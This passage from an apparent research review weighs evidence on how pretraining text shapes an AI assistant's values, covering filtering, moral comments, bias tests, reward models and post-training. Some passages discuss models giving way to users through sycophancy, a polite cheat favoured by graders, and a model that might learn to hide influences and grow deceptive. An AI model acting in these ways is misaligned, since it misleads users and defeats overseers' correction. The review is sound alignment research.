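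For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter model on their whole 500-billion-token collection and another that learned nothing from documents with harm scores of 3 to 5. They also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

In a third condition, the researchers kept the harmful documents and added moral comments. A language model wrote a short first-person reflection on each harmful document and on a random selection of harmless ones with the same total number of tokens. The reflections cited a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and manipulation. The researchers inserted each comment at a random point in its document, after a special marker that later introduces the assistant's replies. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

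All the models then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant cites the constitution. One test gave them four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution. The larger model with comments throughout pretraining chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. It also chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often in two-choice dilemmas for an AI system. The filtered model showed no such improvement in the dilemmas. All the larger models with comments also resisted jailbreaks better than both the ordinary and the filtered model.

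Filtering didn't noticeably change the larger model's priorities either. Minder and colleagues used the dilemmas to rank 16 values for each model. Learning and creativity ranked highest for both the ordinary and filtered models, and privacy and freedom ranked lowest. For the model trained with comments throughout pretraining, truthfulness and justice ranked highest.

The smaller filtered model answered 30% of the constitution test correctly, compared with 26% for the ordinary model and 37% for the model with comments. Guessing would give 25%. With 678 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so filtering may have had no effect. An early version of the work, based on the smaller models, had suggested that filtering might make a model less safe. A reader asked whether this was noise and whether the classifier had missed much of the harmful text. The researchers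 added error bars, some of which overlapped, and concluded only that filtering had no clear benefit. The intervals in the full paper still don't account for chance differences between training runs.

The classifier is a bigger problem than the error bars. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the documents the classifier had flagged. Of 975 documents with the top score of 5, only 2.7% kept it, and 61% turned out to be harmless, including domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Of the documents with a score of 3, 85% got a lower score, which would have kept them in the filtered model's training data. So filtering mostly removed text that wasn't harmful. The rescoring covered only flagged documents, so it also doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

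Subtle endorsement could explain the weak effect of filtering if the documents the filter missed were mostly calm endorsements of harm. But the effect could also be weak because harmful documents of any kind matter little, or because the filter was too inaccurate to remove many of them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to sample documents with scores of 0 to 2 and look for texts like the column about protection plans.

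The comments are more informative about stance because they add a second voice that judges the harmful document, while the document itself stays the same. At the smaller scale, scores on the constitution test fell close to the ordinary model's when Minder and colleagues rewrote the comments in the third person, replaced them with summaries, or kept the comments but stopped the model from learning the harmful documents.

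The failure of third-person comments counts against the claim's second premise, that calm endorsement affects the assistant's character. These comments were calm and gave moral reasons, yet they apparently taught the assistant little because they weren't in its own voice. A business column that calmly approves of cheating the elderly isn't in the assistant's voice either, so it might also have little effect, however reasonable it sounds. This evidence is weak, because even the best small model scored only 12 points above guessing, but it suggests that sounding like an assistant may not be enough for a text to shape the assistant's character.

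*SafeLM* (2025), by Maini and others, filtered web pages for pretraining, rewrote unsafe ones as safer narratives, added refusals and moral education, and marked harmful text with a special token. Minder and colleagues compared the resulting model with their own small ones. Fewer jailbreaks succeeded against it, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6 to 17.2% for their models, and scored lowest on the constitution test. When they applied their own post-training to it, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but more jailbreaks succeeded. Some of its apparent safety was therefore probably a general tendency to refuse.

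SafeLM had ten times as much pretraining text as the small models, and the test can't show which of its changes mattered.

### Tracing toxic output back to training text

The experiments with 4chan and with harm scores started from the training documents, but Coalson and colleagues worked backwards from toxic output. They used influence estimates, as Paulo and colleagues did for bad advice, to find the training documents that most raised the probability of a large set of toxic continuations. This approach bears on whether explicit and implicit toxicity come from separate sources in the training text.

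Removing the most influential documents and retraining a small model didn't work well. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Coalson and colleagues say the results were poor because influential documents contain many ordinary words unrelated to toxicity, and because a long document may be harmless except for one sentence.

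Their method, IF-Guide, therefore scores individual tokens. A token scores highly if learning it makes toxic continuations more likely and harmless ones less likely. They select at most 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the high-scoring ones, and then train the model to avoid predicting them. With $T$ as the set of selected tokens in a document, the training objective is to minimise

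$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log P(x_j) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log P(x_j),$$

where $P(x_j)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_j$ after reading the ones before it. The first sum rewards good predictions of ordinary tokens, as in normal training. The second penalises the model for giving a high probability to a selected token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Coalson and colleagues report that this reduced both explicit and implicit toxicity, at best by ten times compared with untreated models and by three times compared with standard treatments such as preference training. They chose the initial toxic continuations with the same classifier that later graded explicit toxicity, so they were tracing mostly overt toxicity. Yet penalising its sources also reduced implicit toxicity. If stereotypes and microaggressions came from entirely different passages than insults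 do, the penalty should have left them mostly unchanged.

This is evidence against the idea that models learn overt harm only from overt text and subtle harm only from subtle text. It is consistent with a model learning from rants some of what it later expresses politely. But the penalty does more than remove text. A model trained to avoid insulting language might also learn to avoid subjects that lead to insults, such as generalisations about ethnic groups, and would then produce fewer stereotypes wherever it had learned them.

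Researchers could use the same method to test the claim itself. They would start from polite but dishonest answers, such as advice to add a protection plan without asking, instead of toxic continuations, and see whether the most influential training tokens came from calm columns or from rants. This needn't take much compute. Coalson and colleagues estimate that scoring a billion tokens directly with a one-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on an H100, but they brought this down to 7.5 hours by using a much smaller model. Paulo and colleagues found that different models often disagree about which examples are influential, so researchers would still have to confirm the result by retraining.

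### What the experiments varied

The table sets these studies beside the comparison that the per-document reading needs, in which only the register changes.

| Study | Change to pretraining text | Stance | Register | Severity | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | More 4chan posts | Varied | Varied | Varied | Mostly toxicity of continuations |
| Tice and colleagues | More or less text about AI, or AI behaving well or badly | Mostly depiction | Mostly calm | Not matched | Choices as an AI assistant |
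| Minder and colleagues, filtering | No learning from documents scored 3 to 5 | Not controlled | Not controlled | Varied, with many errors | Moral choices, jailbreaks |
| Minder and colleagues, comments | First-person moral comments | Judgement added | Comments always calm | Same documents | Moral choices, jailbreaks |
| SafeLM | Filtering, rewriting, refusals and labels | Varied | Varied | Varied | Jailbreaks, refusals, moral choices |
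| Coalson and colleagues | Penalty on tokens behind toxic output | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Explicit and implicit toxicity |
| None found | Matched calm and abusive endorsements | Always endorsement | Varied | Matched | Behaviour on unrelated questions |

Limited computing power alone doesn't explain the gap in the last row. Each of Li's runs took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips. Producing matched texts in bulk is also feasible, since Tice and colleagues had language models write about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents.

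A test that uses a small model or skips post-training to save compute could easily miss a real effect, though. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the moral comments reduced risky choices by only 2.2 percentage points in the smaller model, compared with 18.2 in the larger one, which took about 6,300 chip-hours to pretrain. The larger model's lead over the ordinary one on the constitution test was only 2.8 points before post-training, but 11.5 points afterwards. If calm and abusive endorsements had equal effects in a one-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, the claim could still be true of a finished assistant.

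## Whether later training removes overt effects and leaves subtle ones

A model might learn as much from an abusive document as from a calm one. The whole-corpus reading could still be true if post-training undoes more of what the model learned from abusive text.

The most relevant evidence comes from research on social bias, which uses psychology's distinction between explicit and implicit bias. Explicit bias is prejudice that people state, for example by agreeing that women belong at home. Implicit bias shows only indirectly, for example when someone is quicker to pair women's names with family than with careers.

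### Bias that models state and bias that they don't

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted both ideas for language models. In the implicit test, a model chose from ten words, such as five typically White and five typically Black names, to go with "good" and "bad". In the explicit test, it rated how much it agreed with the stereotype stated in full. Six finished models showed much more implicit than explicit bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the stereotyped choice about age 86% of the time but never agreed with the stereotype when asked.

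To isolate the effect of post-training, Zhao and colleagues trained two small pretrained Llama models on human preferences about harmlessness and repeated both tests every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range.

This supports the premise less strongly than it appears to, because the two scores aren't comparable. A model can score zero on the explicit test by answering "neutral" to everything, but on the implicit test it has to make a choice. Picking two of the ten words at random produces the stereotyped pairing about 28% of the time ($\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{5}{9}$). Three of the six finished models scored between 27% and 32% on race, which is close to chance.

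Post-training may not be the main cause of the gap between explicit and implicit bias. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, already scored 3% on explicit bias and 72% on implicit bias, while the post-trained version averaged 21% and 68%. These figures don't show that post-training removed explicit bias from this model. The 3% could be misleading, though, because a pretrained model may not answer rating questions sensibly, and anything short of agreement counts as unbiased.

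Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training can make implicit bias worse. They gave the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B thousands of prompts about the words "black" and "white". Implicit prompts asked the model to match the two words with pairs such as "wallet" and "revolver". Explicit prompts asked whether it agreed with the stereotyped match. An unbiased model would score about 50% on the implicit prompts and 0% on the explicit ones.

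| | Pretrained | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit prompts with racially typical names | – | 38.5% |
| Implicit prompts that mention colour | – | 93.6% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the finished model doesn't process the ambiguous prompts as being about race, so its safety training has no effect on them. Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model fit this explanation. The finished version represented "black" and "white" mostly as colours, while the pretrained version represented the colour and race meanings about equally. Inserting activations from a prompt that was clearly about race reduced the smaller model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%.

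If the model is treating "black" as a colour, though, the 91.4% may not measure prejudice against people. Revolvers are often black, and English uses "black" for many bad things that have nothing to do with race. When the test used names, which unambiguously refer to people, the finished model was less biased than chance. Zhao and colleagues also used names for race, which may be why their race scores were so much lower.

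The explanation still bears on the claim about training text, because it implies that post-training works where the model recognises a situation as one its safety training covered. The model could easily fail to recognise the shopkeeper's polite question about presenting the protection plan as such a situation. But that would be because of the question itself, whether the model had learned the trick from the courteous column or from the rant.

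### Dialect and the form of the question

Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models associate speakers of African American English with negative traits, even when the text doesn't mention race. Models trained with human feedback appeared to have the strongest covert prejudice. However, the study compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides feedback.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore did the feedback training themselves, using three methods on Llama 3 8B. They measured covert bias with pairs of tweets that have the same meaning, one in African American English ($x_i$) and one in Standard American English ($y_i$). Each tweet went into a prompt such as "He says '…'. He is", and they compared the probabilities of a trait $t$ as the next word:

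$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}.$$

A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with African American English. For overt bias, they named the racial groups instead.

None of the three methods changed the overall pattern of covert bias much, while overt bias shifted more. This suggests that feedback training leaves covert prejudice in place rather than strengthening it, which is milder than the earlier result. Llama 3 associated both very bad and very good traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English, so the pattern was not simple hostility.

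Barnhart and colleagues found a much weaker contrast between overt and covert bias when they followed the usual order of post-training, in which a model is trained first on example answers and then on preferences. Without the first stage, preference training changed the trait scores by an average of -0.365 for overt bias and 0.175 for covert bias. After the first stage, the changes were only -0.032 and 0.053. Training on example answers may already have altered overt bias, but the preference training that followed did not change overt bias more than covert bias.

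How biased more recent models appear still depends on the task. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the company Enkrypt AI tested seven models on seven tasks, from choosing a leader to filling in a blank. They conclude that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Some of their figures don't fit this conclusion. On an explicit task that involved choosing between people from different groups, GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time but made the stereotyped choice in all its remaining answers. On sentence completion, which is an implicit task, only 57.4% of its answers were stereotyped. Claude Haiku 4.5 had its lowest rate of stereotyped answers, 15.6%, on a different explicit task.

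A second finding relates more closely to the difference between rude and polite harm. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused to match a racial group with a negative description 13.6% of the time, but with a positive one only 3.4% of the time. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. Positive descriptions can also be harmful, since calling one group "pure" supports the same hierarchy as calling another "polluted". But the models also completed most of the negative prompts, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test pretrained versions, so post-training may not be the reason for the difference.

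### Why covert bias need not come from calm text

All of these studies classify a model's output, whereas the premise is about its training text. To apply their results to the premise, we would have to assume that overt text causes overt bias and calm text causes covert bias. But a rant that calls pensioners senile bastards also associates old age with confusion, and a model could learn that association without ever repeating the insult.

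The invented example below shows how much this assumption matters. In both cases, the model starts with 100 units each of overt and covert bias, and post-training removes 90% of the overt bias and none of the covert.

| Bias before and after post-training | Abuse teaches both kinds | Abuse teaches mainly the overt kind |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, from abusive text | 80 → 8 | 95 → 9.5 |
| Covert, from abusive text | 60 → 60 | 5 → 5 |
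| Overt, from calm text | 20 → 2 | 5 → 0.5 |
| Covert, from calm text | 40 → 40 | 95 → 95 |
| Share of the remaining bias that came from abuse | 62% | 13% |

In both cases, a researcher who tested only the models would see overt bias fall from 100 to 10 and covert bias stay the same. Yet most of the remaining bias comes from abuse in the first case and from calm text in the second. The little evidence on sources suggests that overt and implicit toxicity share some of them, since Coalson and colleagues reduced implicit toxicity by penalising the sources of mostly overt toxicity.

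Much implicit bias may come from text that doesn't endorse it. To test job stereotypes, Zhao and colleagues chose pairs of occupations with very different proportions of men and women in US labour statistics. Five of the six finished models made the stereotyped choice at least 89% of the time. A model trained only on accurate, neutral descriptions of who does which job might do the same. Its choices would then reflect knowledge rather than a disposition to treat people unfairly, although that knowledge could still lead to unfair decisions.

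Researchers could test the assumption with models like those Li's group trained on different amounts of 4chan text. The dialect test needs only next-word probabilities, so it works even on small models without post-training. If the models trained on more 4chan posts had more covert bias, and kept it after treatment removed their abusive language, overt text would be one source of the subtle effects that survive. Nobody seems to have published this test.

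### Values in the reward model

Post-training is also limited because its tools come from pretrained models. Developers often train the assistant to give answers that a reward model scores highly. They usually make the reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of better and worse answers.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Earlier work had found the contrast between "freedom" and "love"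 even in two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma.

They then trained their own reward models from the two families with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. In a run with 77,000 pairs from another source, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped closing. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

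In one respect, this is better evidence for the premise than the bias tests, because it traces a difference to the pretrained models, and no toxicity filter or safety training would target that difference. It also suggests how a subtle fault could escape correction. If the reward model was trained on the same business columns as the assistant, it may give a good score to advice to add protection plans unasked.

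A preference for freedom over love isn't harmful, and Christian and colleagues didn't trace it to any particular kind of text. They measured one-word answers and didn't test whether a preference learned from abusive text would be easier to remove.

### Whether post-training swamps pretraining

Some researchers doubt that the mix of pretraining text matters much for a finished assistant. In a discussion of *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist's essay about how underspecified the assistant's character is, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) argued that discussion of misaligned AI in pretraining data does affect a model's initial expectations, but that these "get massively swamped by post-training". In his toy model, the extra text shifts the balance between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, and post-training shifts it by orders of magnitude more. His argument was about discussion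 of AI, but it would also apply to text that endorses harm.

A formula that Christian and colleagues use for reward training helps to show when it works. In the ideal case, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$ changes as follows:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{after}}(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(b)} \times e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}.$$

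Here $\pi$ is the probability of an answer, $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the rewards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows them. If the rewards differ a lot, the last factor outweighs the original ratio from pretraining. If they are equal, that factor is 1 and no amount of training changes the ratio.

Suppose a bad persona starts at odds of 1 to 99, and extra text adds two bits in its favor, which multiplies its odds by four. If post-training then applies 20 bits against the persona, its share ends up at about four in a hundred million instead of one, and nobody would notice the difference. Post-training could plausibly have that strong an effect on an abusive persona, which gets low rewards on almost every question. But if the persona is a polite cheat whose answers earn the same rewards as a decent adviser's, post-training leaves its share at 3.9%, compared with 1% without the extra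 text. Even then, just three bits of relevant training, such as some examples about dealing fairly with customers, would more than cancel the effect of the extra text.

The usual reply to the swamping argument is that post-training only selects among characters learned in pretraining, and many of these characters may behave equally well during post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* and a course based on the RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, both describe post-training as this kind of selection. The reply depends on the assumption that post-training adds little new.

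Sycophancy tests that assumption well because it is a fault that is expressed politely. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows 29 families of models from pretraining to release and compares which questions each version gives way on when a user disagrees. The pretrained versions had a median similarity of 0.03 to the released models, on a scale where the released model scores 1. In the OLMo 3 family, checkpoints from one post-training route never scored above 0.23 for similarity to the final model of a sibling route, while checkpoints from that model's own route rose above 0.9. The pattern of sycophancy therefore seems to form mostly in post-training. Total sycophancy rose in some families and fell in others, so post-training didn't reliably remove it.

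Post-training can also weaken a calmly taught value even when it doesn't target that value. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started from models that had learned compassion for animals in a stage between pretraining and post-training. After further training on helpfulness, the models scored 32 percentage points lower on an English test of that compassion than after further training on computer code. So whether a disposition survives may depend heavily on what the later examples are about, and learning it from calm text doesn't guarantee that it will. In the pretraining experiments of Tice and colleagues, some effects survived post-training, while others disappeared or even reversed.

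Other participants in the discussion questioned whether post-training consistently pushes models towards good behaviour. Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, also doubts that changing what models read about AI would help much. But he pointed out that developers will probably reward some bad behaviour because they fail to notice it. In the formula, a cheat who pleases the graders gets a higher reward than an honest adviser, so post-training would favour the cheat. An assistant could then become subtly dishonest without having learned dishonesty from web text that endorses it.

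A commenter called janus described how training could turn an overt influence into a covert one. If a later model tends to imitate Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot persona notorious for hostile behaviour, developers might penalise every mention of Sydney. The model could then learn to hide the influence rather than lose it, and might become more deceptive in general. This is speculation, but if it is right, some of the subtle harm left in a finished assistant would have come from overtly harmful text.
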